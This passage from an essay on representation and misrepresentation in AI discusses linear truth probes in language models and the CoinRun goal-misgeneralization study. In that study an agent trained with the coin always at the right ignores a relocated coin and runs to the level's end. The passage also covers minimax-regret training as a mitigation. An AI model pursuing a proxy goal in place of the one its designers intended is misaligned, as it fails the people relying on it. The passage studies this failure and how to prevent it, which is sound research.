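Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) found that more capable models had more consistent truth directions, though some models had no consistent direction. Probes trained on simple statements could also work on more complex ones and on answers to questions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argued that probes shouldn't have to sort every statement into true or false, and found a third signal, for statements that were neither, in tests on 16 models. A probe with only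 two answers must label such a statement true or false, so its output is little evidence of what the model represents.

Activations on popular falsehoods are harder to interpret. Suppose a probe's direction indicates "true" for the statement that horses sleep only standing up. Two explanations predict this activation. The direction may mean "commonly believed" and be correct, or it may mean "true" and the model shares the popular mistake.

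A better test would use falsehoods that most people believe but that the model can reliably correct in its answers. If the direction still indicated "true" for these, "commonly believed" would be the better label. If it indicated "false", that would favour the label "true", although the direction might instead track what experts believe. Without such a test, the evidence doesn't settle which label is right, but that isn't yet a reason to think the content itself is indeterminate.

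### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues used rewards to train an agent to play *CoinRun*, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels made this failure much less common.

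The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, so its behaviour was a failure. It is less clear whether any of its internal states was false. Suppose a state G makes the agent run to the right.

| Candidate content of G | When the coin lies to the agent's left |
|---|---|
| The coin is to the right | False |
| The end of the level is to the right | True |

The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin and would have earned nothing for reaching the end of the level without it. This favours the first content, by the same reasoning Millikan uses to conclude that the frog represents food. But if the agent would run right wherever the coin was, G isn't sensitive to the coin's position, which favours the second. G might also be just an instruction to run right, in which case it doesn't represent where anything is and can't misrepresent the level. The agent's behaviour is the same in all three cases,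 so researchers would have to examine the network to find out whether G carries information about the level and how the agent uses it.

More recent work has tried to prevent this failure, and doing so doesn't require knowing what G means. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), trace the failure to training that maximises the average reward. If only one level in 1,000 has the coin somewhere else, an agent that always runs to the end still gets up to 99.9 per cent of the possible reward, so training does little to change its behaviour. They studied methods that concentrate training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In simple grid worlds, these methods made agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal, but didn't always prevent it.

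Such training also changes the evidence about content, because a state that tracks only the end of the level no longer explains how the agent succeeds when coins are in many places. If G changes with the coin's position and guides the agent towards it, there is good reason to think G represents where the coin is. An occasional run in the wrong direction could then be an error about the coin, provided that G caused it and not some later step.
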